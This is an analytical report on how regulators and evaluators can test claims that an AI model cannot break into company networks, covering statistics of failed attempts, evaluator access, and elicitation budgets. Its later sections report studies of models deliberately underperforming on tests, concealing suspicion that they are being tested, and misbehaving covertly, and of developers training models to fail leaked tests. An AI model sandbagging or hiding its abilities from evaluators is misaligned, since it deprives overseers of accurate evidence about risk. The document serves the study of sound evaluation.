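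A deeper complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of differences from real work: a computer can score every task, no other people or programs interfere, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. OpenAI's internal figures support the complaint. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its researchers' tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is far from completing week-long tasks, though the share doubled in seven months.

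A time horizon is therefore a poor pass mark for the intrusion claim, but a good check on whether the claim is plausible. If a model has a 40-hour horizon on security tasks but never completes a 15-hour exercise, the regulator should check the test for faults before accepting the result.

### What fifty failures show

If the model extracts the customer records once, and reviewers confirm that it broke in rather than exploiting a fault in the exercise, the claim that it "cannot" do so is false. Failed attempts only put an upper limit on how often it succeeds.

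The limit is easy to work out. If the model has a chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 50 attempts without a success, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no higher than 5.8%. But at that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once.

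| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still allowed, at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

The intrusion claim sets the limit at a 5% success rate, so 59 attempts without a success would establish it, but 50 would not quite be enough. If all five attempts in The Last Ones failed, the model could still have a success rate of nearly half. The 5% limit may also be too high. If a criminal can afford 100 attempts, the regulator should want a rate nearer 0.1%, and at 100 million tokens per attempt, the evaluator would need about 300 billion tokens to show it.

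Attackers do face limits. Failed attempts on a real company set off alarms, and *AgentCyberRange* found that models tripped decoy machines and left traces that defenders could see. But a criminal who fails at one company can move on to the next, and 100 attempts spread across many companies is not many.

The two sides should also agree in advance what one success in 50 would mean. That result would refute "cannot" but not "fewer than 5%", because it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 9%.

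These calculations all assume that the attempts are independent, like rolls of a die, but often they aren't. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an evaluator picks a network where the model always fails, the fiftieth attempt adds almost no information about that network and none about others. If the evaluator makes five attempts on each of ten networks, and all five attempts on a given network always have the same result, it effectively has ten observations instead of 50, and the limit rises from 5.8% to 26%.

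Attempts can also fail together because they share a fault, such as a broken tool or an opening instruction that the model misreads. An attacker who fixes the fault may succeed on most attempts. To test a claim about company networks in general, an evaluator with a fixed budget should spread its attempts over many networks rather than repeat a single exercise. *RangeFactory* did this by making one attempt on each network under each condition. The evaluator should still repeat some attempts, because *AgentCyberRange* found that the same model's results varied from one run to the next.

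### Leaked questions

Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its score. Evaluators can look for it by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. A model that does much better on the old questions was probably trained on them. Evaluators can also reword the old questions or change the numbers in them.

Keeping questions private is the more reliable defence. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, notes that METR has left most of its problems unpublished for this reason, and METR runs them only through services that agree not to keep the data. Another option is to generate new tests by computer. *RangeFactory* built its networks from 287 different attack chains, and a regulator could order a new batch for each model. But the networks contain published flaws, so a model may already have learned how to exploit them even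 if it has never seen the network. This is acceptable in a security test because criminals also exploit published flaws.

Leaked test questions tend to raise a model's score, which works against a developer claiming that the model *cannot* do something. The greater danger is that a developer that knows the questions can train the model to fail or refuse them while leaving the underlying ability intact. A model trained this way could fail a leaked intrusion exercise 59 times in a row and still break into other networks easily.

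### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A proxy task supports a claim of inability only if the harm requires the ability it tests. In Barnett and Thiergart's terms, a model that fails the proxy must also be unable to do the dangerous thing. The intrusion exercise, The Last Ones, might not meet this condition because it includes reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. A model that is bad at this would fail the exercise, yet it might still break into a real company's network by persuading an employee to hand over a password. An evaluator can reduce the problem by including several routes to the database or by testing persuasion separately.

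The condition is reversed for claims that a model *can* do something, where success at the proxy has to be enough for success at the real task. Simulated networks are often easier than real ones because nobody is defending them. A single exercise can be so easy that passing it doesn't prove a model is dangerous, and also so narrow that failing it doesn't prove the model is safe.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions from results much beyond the settings of the test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that regulators ask for a "validity case", a written argument that connects the measurement to the claim and limits reliance on the result to what the evidence supports. It warns that filling in a documentation checklist cannot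 supply that connection. For the intrusion claim, the argument would have to explain why a system's failure on one simulated network is evidence of how it would perform on a hospital's network.

### Training compute as a cheap proxy

Laws often avoid these difficulties by setting thresholds for training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. A common way to estimate it is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 calculations to train. That is just under the 10^25 threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26.

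A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and anyone with the computing bills can check the figure. Checking it doesn't require agreement on what counts as a cyberattack, and a model can't change the result by deliberately underperforming, as it could on a capability test. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, so the threshold covers most of the models that regulators worry about and exempts small companies.

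But the relationship between training compute and capability changes over time. Barnett and Thiergart argue that predicting capabilities also requires tracking the model's design, the quality of its data and improvements in training methods. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Models just under a fixed compute threshold therefore become more capable each year. The threshold also doesn't count the computing power that a model uses after training, when a larger token budget can turn a failed attack into a successful one.

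Compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers have to run tests. It is not evidence for or against the intrusion claim, so a developer that reports a low compute figure instead of running a test has not shown whether the claim is true.

### Declaring assumptions in advance

Every step from harm to pass mark depends on an assumption that could be wrong. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list these assumptions, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. They also want the list published unless it would suggest ways to attack. For the intrusion claim, the developer would have to defend at least three assumptions: that stealing records over a network is the attack to worry about, that a model which fails the exercise could not succeed by an easier route, and that the evaluator obtained the model's best performance.

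Writing this down before the test makes it harder to explain away a bad result. If a developer has agreed that the exercise represents a real attack, it cannot easily call the exercise unrealistic once its model succeeds. The evaluator also can't quietly drop the networks where the model did well or badly. The regulator can use the list to decide where to spend money, since one weak assumption can undermine the results of many careful test runs.

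Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that regulators could halt development if a developer fails to justify its assumptions. This is contentious because, by their own account, nobody can currently justify many of those assumptions. They think the assumptions may be defensible when the risk is people misusing a model, since evaluators can at least try to match what an attacker knows. When the risk is a model acting on its own, they see no clear way to show that evaluators have thought of every route to harm or found the limit of the model's abilities.

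Claims about future models are even harder to test. Developers watch for precursors, which are abilities expected to appear before a dangerous one, such as ordinary programming before writing hidden malicious code, and promise to stop when they appear. This works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor and appears long enough after it for someone to notice the gap. Barnett and Thiergart say no method exists to predict whether there will be a gap or how large it will be.

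Applied strictly, their rule would stop the most advanced work now. Someone who thinks the danger is extreme may welcome that. Others will object that regulators in every field act on incomplete evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* takes a milder view, that the evidence required should depend on how severe an error would be and whether anyone could reverse it. A company that publishes its model's weights should have to meet a higher standard than one that can still switch the model off. The duty to declare assumptions does not depend on the duty to halt, and the case for it is much stronger, because declaring assumptions takes little effort and gives the regulator something to check.

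The assumption that developers can most easily weaken without lying is that the evaluator got the model to do its best. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators may need versions without safety training, and the ability to train the model further, even if the public gets only a monitored connection. An evaluator with access only to the public product cannot honestly say it tested the model with "safeguards off", as the intrusion claim requires.

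## Deciding how much access the evaluator needs

An evaluator has to ask for more than a version of the model with its safeguards off. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. A developer can provide plenty of one but too little of another. An evaluator will achieve little with the complete weights for three days or a chat window for six months.

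| Part of access | What the evaluator gains | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Finds abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and measures them more precisely | Theft or copying of the model, misuse of an unprotected version |
| Information | Knows where to look, and can check the company's own claims | Rivals learn its training methods, attackers learn how its filters work |
| Time | Can build new tests, repair broken ones and repeat them | Staff costs and a later release |

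### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. The basic technique is repetition. For the intrusion claim, the evaluator would run the exercise at least 59 times, vary the instructions and tools, and count how often the model extracts the records. The evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on how good they are at prompting.

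Grey-box access also shows the evaluator some of the model's internal values. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an evaluator who can see these probabilities needs far fewer attempts to measure a rare behavior. Suppose a 20-token command opens a protected database. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.7, the chance that it writes the whole command is 0.7^20, or about 0.08%. An evaluator who could only sample outputs would need about 3,750 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the command once. With token probabilities, the evaluator can feed in the command and calculate its probability in one run. But this only works if the evaluator already knows which command to test. A break-in can succeed through many different commands, and each depends on how the network responded to the previous one, so token probabilities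 help more with question sets than with the intrusion exercise.

With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change every part of the model. It can read the model's activations, the numbers the model computes between receiving a prompt and giving an answer. For example, it can record activations while the model produces true and false statements, train a simple classifier (a probe) to tell the two sets of activations apart, and run the probe during a test. It can also fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its weights by training it on extra examples. If a model has learned to hide an ability, a little training on correct answers may bring it back.

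The boundaries between these terms vary. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples as grey-box access, and reserve "white-box" for evaluators who can also change the training objective. An access agreement should therefore list the operations the evaluator can perform, whichever term it uses.

### Why a version that does not refuse matters most

For a capability test, a model without safeguards is more useful to the evaluator than most internal details, and testing it requires only black-box access. To provide one, the developer has to switch off the filters, which run outside the model, and use a separate "helpful-only" version that never had refusal training. The separate version is needed because refusal training changes the model's weights.

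Suppose a model could complete the intrusion exercise in 10% of attempts, but declines or gives up nine times out of ten because of its refusal training. Its measured success rate falls to 1%. An evaluator who makes 59 attempts has a 55% chance of seeing no successes and wrongly concluding that the claim stands. With the helpful-only version, the chance of that mistake is 0.2%.

The evaluator could discard the attempts in which the model openly refuses, but a low-effort attempt looks much like a real inability to do the task. The model's written reasoning sometimes shows the difference. Token probabilities and details of the architecture would do little to keep the evaluator from underestimating the model.

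Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use the helpful-only version to carry out a real cyberattack. That risk is a good reason to vet evaluators and monitor what leaves the test environment, but not to give them the filtered product instead.

### Information and time

Four kinds of information help an evaluator: the training data, the settings of the released system, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. If the evaluator knows which hazardous subjects the developer left in the training data, it knows where to look first. The system prompt (hidden instructions that a product adds to every conversation) may show that a model failed because someone told it to avoid a subject. Internal reports can show that the developer's staff got much further than the evaluator did.

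Small disclosures can be useful too. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR still had to take OpenAI's word for it, but a false confirmation would be a specific lie that a later investigation could expose. Detailed disclosures are riskier for the developer. A list of safeguards reveals little, but the exact score at which a filter blocks a request would help an attacker stay just below it.

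Developers cut evaluators' time more often than any other part of their access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test it. With so little time, evaluators mostly rely on tests they already have, and they can't rerun the ones that break. A longer period costs more, and the developer may keep changing the model during it and release something different from what the evaluator tested.

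The speed of the connection matters as much as the number of days. If the model processes 1,000 tokens a second (an invented figure), one attempt at the intrusion exercise that uses its full budget of 100 million tokens takes about 28 hours. Running 59 such attempts would take 68 days one after another, or three and a half days with 20 running at a time. A developer could grant the full 20 business days and still make the test impossible to finish by limiting how many attempts can run at once.

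### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into three levels of access and match each level to a standard in the EU Code of Practice. They think "appropriate" access under the Code can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including written reasoning, helpful-only versions and filters that the evaluator can switch off | Adds token probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data and the filters' responses | Adds full activations and gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the output), and custom training objectives |
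| Information | System prompt, tools, outline of the training data, description of the safeguards | Adds technical settings and the developer's test methods | Adds full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the data and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
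| Suits | Minor updates and models that pose low systemic risk | Models with a significant jump in capability | Step changes in capability, where the release decision depends on the result |

AL1 is more demanding than the label "minimal" suggests. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time to meet it. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the least access that signatories to the Code owe their evaluators, but this is partly an inference. The Code requires access to the least protected versions of a model for monitoring after release, and they reason that giving the same access before release would be about the same burden for a developer.

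The match between AL3 and "more innovative" is open to dispute. In January 2026, the paper found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access, so it placed that access beyond the state of the art. Four months later, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) urged governments to treat access to fine-tuning and activations as state of the art for testing whether humans could lose control of a model. If the EU's AI Office agreed, developers would find it harder to treat such access as optional. Apollo would benefit from such a rule because its business is testing models.

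The same access label can mean different things in different papers. Hurel and colleagues adopt AL1 to AL3 in their RUSI study but place raw written reasoning and system prompts at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. Access levels also differ from AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence a whole audit provides.

### Seven risks for the developer

The RUSI taskforce set out what could go wrong when a developer gives a private evaluator access to a closed model. It identified seven risks:

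- **Model theft:** someone takes the weights, or trains a copy on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone plants hidden behaviour or removes safety controls.
- **Jailbreaks:** someone finds prompts that get round the safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone leaks material by mistake.
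- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** a login keeps working after the test ends.

The taskforce's matrix rates each risk for each kind of access, and adds a column for weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" that it helps appreciably, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly.

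| Risk | Sending queries | Changing the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreaks | High | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | High |

Queries carry a medium risk of theft because they are enough to distill a model, and a high risk of jailbreaks because a jailbreak is a query. Once a model is on sale, every customer can send queries, so an evaluator that tests the public version adds very little to either risk. The ratings therefore matter mainly for unreleased and helpful-only versions.

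The ability to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access in the matrix. An intruder could use it to remove safety controls or install a hidden trigger, and could keep making changes if nobody cancelled the login. But much of this danger depends on the altered model reaching other people. A developer can give the evaluator a separate copy, leaving the public version unchanged, and delete the copy after the test.

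The matrix rates the risk of theft as high for reading a model's internals, because someone who can read the weights can steal them. A developer therefore runs less risk of theft by letting an evaluator fine-tune a copy of the model without seeing its weights.

The taskforce proposes mostly ordinary security measures. It suggests guarding against theft with environments that block exports and a contractual duty to destroy data, and against stolen or forgotten logins with hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically. Developers are responsible for the technical work, and most of the procedures and contract terms are a joint responsibility.

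Developers' staff took part in the study's workshops, and Google, which supported the study, has a commercial interest in how risky outside access appears. The study still argues for wider access with protections. It doesn't cover access by government regulators, which can penalize leaks and may have their own secure facilities.

### Access through a controlled interface

A developer can let evaluators use some grey-box and white-box techniques without releasing the weights. Under structured access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluator works through an interface that permits only certain operations. To fine-tune a model, for example, the evaluator uploads worked examples, the servers train a separate copy on them, and the evaluator then prompts that copy. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning and token probabilities in this way. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2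 is feasible for leading developers now.

An interface still leaks a little information about the model's internals. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out the dimensions of a commercial model's internal layers. A developer can reduce the leak by rounding the probabilities or limiting how many requests an evaluator makes, but this makes the test somewhat less precise.

The evaluator's privacy is also at risk, because its questions and training examples all pass through the developer's machines. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that people cannot fully trust an evaluation's independence or results if the evaluator lacks privacy. RUSI's proposals would reduce that privacy, because they include recording evaluators' sessions and reviewing their queries. The two sides could agree to log connection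 times and the amount of data leaving the server, which would reveal many attempted thefts without storing the questions. An evaluator whose questions are classified will want stronger protection, such as a secure enclave.

### Whether more access gives better evidence

The case against relying on black-box tests goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, their choice of inputs biases the result, and outputs alone can mislead them about why a model behaved as it did.

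Later experiments support this. Apollo reports that when Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs that the model suspected a test 6.5% of the time. The model wrote this down only 0.8% of the time, so an evaluator who read only its reasoning would have missed most of these suspicions. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the o3 model's written reasoning to remove thoughts about being tested, and the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Ordinary black-box access does not allow such edits. Both findings concern propensity, so they are relevant to the intrusion claim only if the model might also hide its abilities when it suspects a test.

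*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, provides a more direct test. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a second team tried to identify the underperformers. Using prompts, transcripts and probes, the second team classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. When it could also fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly, still worse than guessing. But a single worked example of the test task restored the full performance of every underperforming model.

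More access therefore did not make the evaluators good at identifying which models were hiding abilities. Fine-tuning did recover the hidden ability, which is what a regulator needs when the claim is that a model cannot do something. However, the researchers had trained these models to underperform, and such models may be easier to restore than one that hides its abilities without having been deliberately trained to. The tests also had clear right answers, whereas one worked example of the intrusion exercise would be a record of an entire break-in, which takes far more effort to produce.

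AI companies have promised outsiders access to their operations, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the main objection, that someone still has to turn that access into useful results. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, shows how hard this can be. An evaluator has to check an agent's whole sequence of actions for shortcuts, and agents produce so many records that evaluators use other AI systems to read them, which introduces errors of its own. Testing some agents on one hacking benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars each. An evaluator without enough staff or money would gain little from white-box access.

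Gasser (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, worries instead that the tests come from the same competitive industry as the models and are shaped by the same incentives. Deeper access does not remove that problem, and may worsen it if evaluators soften their findings to keep their access. Some evaluators still want to work inside the companies, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November.

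These objections show that a regulator should not accept a list of access rights as proof that a model is safe, but not that evaluators can manage with less access. Without a helpful-only version of the model, which is trained not to refuse requests, an evaluator cannot tell whether the original model refused a task or was unable to do it, however careful its methods are. Every extra form of access burdens the developer, so the evaluator should be able to explain why it needs each one.

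### The least access that settles the claim

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Limited access undermines that evidence in specific ways. To decide what access to request, the evaluator lists the ways the test could give the wrong answer, finds the least access that would address each one, and drops any request that addresses none of them.

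For the claim that the model cannot complete the intrusion exercise unaided, the main danger is a false negative.

| How the test could miss the ability | Least access that deals with it | When to ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses, or a filter blocks it | Helpful-only version with filters off | At the start |
| Attempts run out of tokens or time | Full token budget, 20 attempts at once, 20 business days | At the start |
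| Hidden instructions hold the model back | System prompt and settings | At the start |
| The developer's staff have better tools or prompts | Internal results on similar tasks, and the agent software behind them | At the start |
| The model underperforms deliberately | Fine-tuning through a controlled interface | If the model fails the exercise |
| Fine-tuning fails and the reasoning looks suspicious | Activations, through the same interface | Only then |

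The first four items are close to AL1, with some of the developer's internal results added. If the model extracts the records often enough to refute the claim of inability, the evaluator can stop, because further access could not make the claim true. The evaluator needs deeper access only if the model keeps failing. The evaluator should still secure the right to fine-tune the model before the test begins, since a developer that has just seen a good result has little reason to agree to a harder test.

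Nothing in the list requires a copy of the weights, the full training data or the design of the filters. A different claim could justify asking for those. For example, to check that the filters stop attackers, the evaluator would need the filters' responses and perhaps their thresholds, and the helpful-only version would matter much less.

If the developer refuses to allow fine-tuning, the regulator can settle for the narrower claim that the model cannot complete the exercise with prompts and tools alone. That may be enough if the model's weights are secure and it shows no sign of deliberately underperforming, but it is not enough if customers can fine-tune the model, because they could try to train it to complete the exercise.

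## Drawing out the most the model can do

An evaluator with a helpful-only model, a fast connection and 20 business days can still underestimate what the model can do. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. Many tests do little of this, giving the model one chance to answer and a modest token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares this to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. A model that fails under those conditions may be able to do the task with more tokens.

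In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much elicitation improves a model. They converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with compute C and then given a web browser scores as well as a plain model trained with compute C′, the browser's gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5 and some were above 20, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single figure. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into ordinary training, so the multiples won't be the same for today's models, but far more people can still afford to improve a model than to train one.

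### Prompts, tools and computing time

Better prompting is the remedy that needs the fewest resources. In the 2023 survey, showing a model a few solved examples produced a gain above 26 on one set of language tests, and asking it to think step by step produced a gain above 9 on many tests. Neither method requires training, but both make each answer take more computation.

Tools and the software around the model, often called a scaffold, cost more because somebody has to build them. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, and summarises earlier work when the record grows too long for the model to process. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of the same tasks varied 33-fold between agent set-ups. A model with a wasteful scaffold may run out of budget on a task it could otherwise have finished.

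In its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI said that its scores on a well-known programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. CAISI gave every model the same budget so that it could compare them. An equal budget is reasonable for ranking models, but the resulting scores don't show what any of them is unable to do.

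Tools can also inflate a score. On a set of 40 hacking puzzles, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the solution online.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has the most detailed measurements of how much extra computing time improves results. AISI and the security company Irregular reran private hacking tests with much larger budgets than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain costs more than the last. Individual runs still cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

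A later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured the effect in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeeded 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they did equally well on tasks that take about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so an evaluator that keeps the same token budget each year will miss more of each new model's ability.

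How much extra tokens help depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on very hard mathematics problems, but a far larger budget increase added almost nothing on a test of medical conversations. AISI suspects that gains are greatest where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit.

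Letting the model submit more than one answer also raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the test. On an exam of expert knowledge, the gain was 25 points if the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points if it didn't. An evaluator should give the model whatever feedback a real user would have, since a hacker finds out at once whether a password works, while a novice in a laboratory has nobody to tell them that the model's advice is wrong.

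### The same claim with ten times the budget

The Last Ones, the simulated company network, can serve as the exercise for the intrusion claim. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI reports that no model it tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The results at 100 million tokens come from a joint study, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that its developer planned to release with open weights.

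| Tokens per attempt | Two most reliable US models | Kimi K3 | Claim of success in "fewer than 5% of attempts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | No completions expected | No completions expected | Appears to stand for all three |
| 100 million | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Fails for the US models, undecided for Kimi K3 |

The entries for 10 million tokens are inferred from the 30-million-token minimum. An evaluator with a 10-million-token budget could run the exercise 59 times, see it fail every time, and report with 95% confidence that the claim stands. The calculation would be correct, but only for attackers who stop at 10 million tokens.

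The larger budget reverses the verdict on the two US models. A model with a true success rate of 5% would succeed six or more times out of ten only about three times in a million. Kimi K3's single success disproves the claim that it cannot do the task, but a model with a 5% success rate would succeed at least once in ten attempts 40% of the time, so the evaluator would need more attempts to reach a verdict.

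Ten attempts at 10 million tokens cost about as much as one at 100 million, but they can't replace it because each attempt starts from the beginning. The larger budget is also affordable. If costs rise in proportion to tokens, 59 attempts at 100 million tokens would cost about $7,000, even at the highest cost per run in AISI's earlier study.

### Training a model to its worst case

Removing refusals and training the model on the task are the most expensive remedies. They matter most for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the weights can do both. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions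 of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first trained the model further with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained separate versions for biology and for cybersecurity.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Answering biology questions with a web browser | 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, with a terminal and a browser |
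| Comparison | OpenAI's o3 without refusals, and three open-weight models | The public version of o3, which rarely refused |
| Result | One point above o3 on one of four internal tests and below it on the rest; generally ahead of the open-weight models | No clear gain on professional-level puzzles; no success on simulated networks without hints |

Most of the improvement in biology came from stopping the model's refusals and giving it a browser. On one written test, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts' score of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused, and browsing seldom helped. The model failed mainly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and abandoning promising approaches.

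OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for models that need stronger protections. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety group concluded that the retrained version of gpt-oss did not reach High either, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

The study is good evidence that an attacker with those resources, using those methods in mid-2025, would probably not have made gpt-oss much more capable than o3 on these tests. It is also fair evidence that the release added little to what other open-weight models could already do. OpenAI did not give those other models the same training, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead.

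The study by Wallace and colleagues does not show that gpt-oss can never become dangerous. They list several things that could have produced a stronger model, including larger training sets, better scaffolds, teams of agents, and restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Better scaffolds might fix some of the general weaknesses that limited the model in cybersecurity. OpenAI also chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the release decision. Outsiders can repeat the work only once the weights are public, which is too late to change that decision.

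The researchers themselves note a further problem with comparing a model to other open-weight models. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last one released, capabilities can reach a dangerous level in small steps, without any single release looking like the cause. A regulator therefore needs an absolute limit on capability as well as a comparison.

### Deciding when to stop

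An evaluator can always try another prompt or use another million tokens, so it has to decide in advance how much effort is enough. The natural standard is the effort and resources a plausible misuser could put in. For the intrusion claim, that misuser might be a criminal with a few thousand dollars and no access to the model's weights.

| Resource | What the criminal has | What the evaluator does | What it records as untried |
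|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | A few thousand dollars | 59 attempts at 100 million tokens | Larger budgets |
| Tools | Free hacking software | Installs the same software in advance | Paid software, teams of agents |
| Skill | Can write a prompt and start again | Uses ten opening prompts written by specialists | Human help during an attempt |
| Further training | None | Fine-tunes only to check for deliberate underperformance | Large-scale training on attacks |

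The regulator can use the last column to see when a result has expired. If the developer starts letting customers run teams of agents, the evaluator has to test again.

The length of the task gives a first estimate of the budget. AISI found that work which takes a person a minute costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work costs millions, and a week's work costs billions. The evaluator can then check whether the score has stopped rising. If y(B) is the score in percentage points with a budget of B tokens, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures the remaining growth as

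g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the gain to expect from a tenfold increase if the trend continues. Below 1 point, the paper counts the growth as weak. Suppose a model completes 50% of the steps in the exercise with 50 million tokens and 53% with 100 million. Then g is about 10, so the evaluator has found only a lower limit on what the model can do. In the study's own data, all ten models tested on short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

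This check can mislead when the score counts only complete successes. A model that never finishes The Last Ones with 5 million or 10 million tokens has a g of zero, which looks like a plateau, yet it might finish with 30 million. The evaluator should apply the check to the number of steps completed, which starts to rise with far fewer tokens.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It falls at first as larger budgets produce more successes, then rises when extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is roughly what a sensible attacker would spend per success. If that is $200 per break-in, a criminal with a few thousand dollars could expect several successful break-ins.

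The evaluator then needs a margin, because people will find better ways to use the model after the test. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer": taking precautions at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. For the intrusion claim, reaching the seventh of the nine milestones could trigger restrictions rather than just further tests. Alternatively, the evaluator could use a larger budget than the criminal has today. If the price of tokens fell tenfold while the model was on the market, someone who can now afford attempts of 100 million tokens could later afford attempts of a billion. AISI is still developing ways to predict the results of such expensive runs from cheaper ones. The margin should be largest for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

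### Whether enough effort makes every model look dangerous

Developers may object that an evaluator with unlimited effort could make any model look dangerous. A weak model will eventually find an answer by chance if it gets enough attempts, and enough training on attacks may give it an ability it didn't already have.

The objection is partly right. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone looking for flaws in published software could make that many attempts in private, but an intruder on a live network probably could not. Counting a success that took hundreds of attempts as proof that the model can break into companies would be a false positive.

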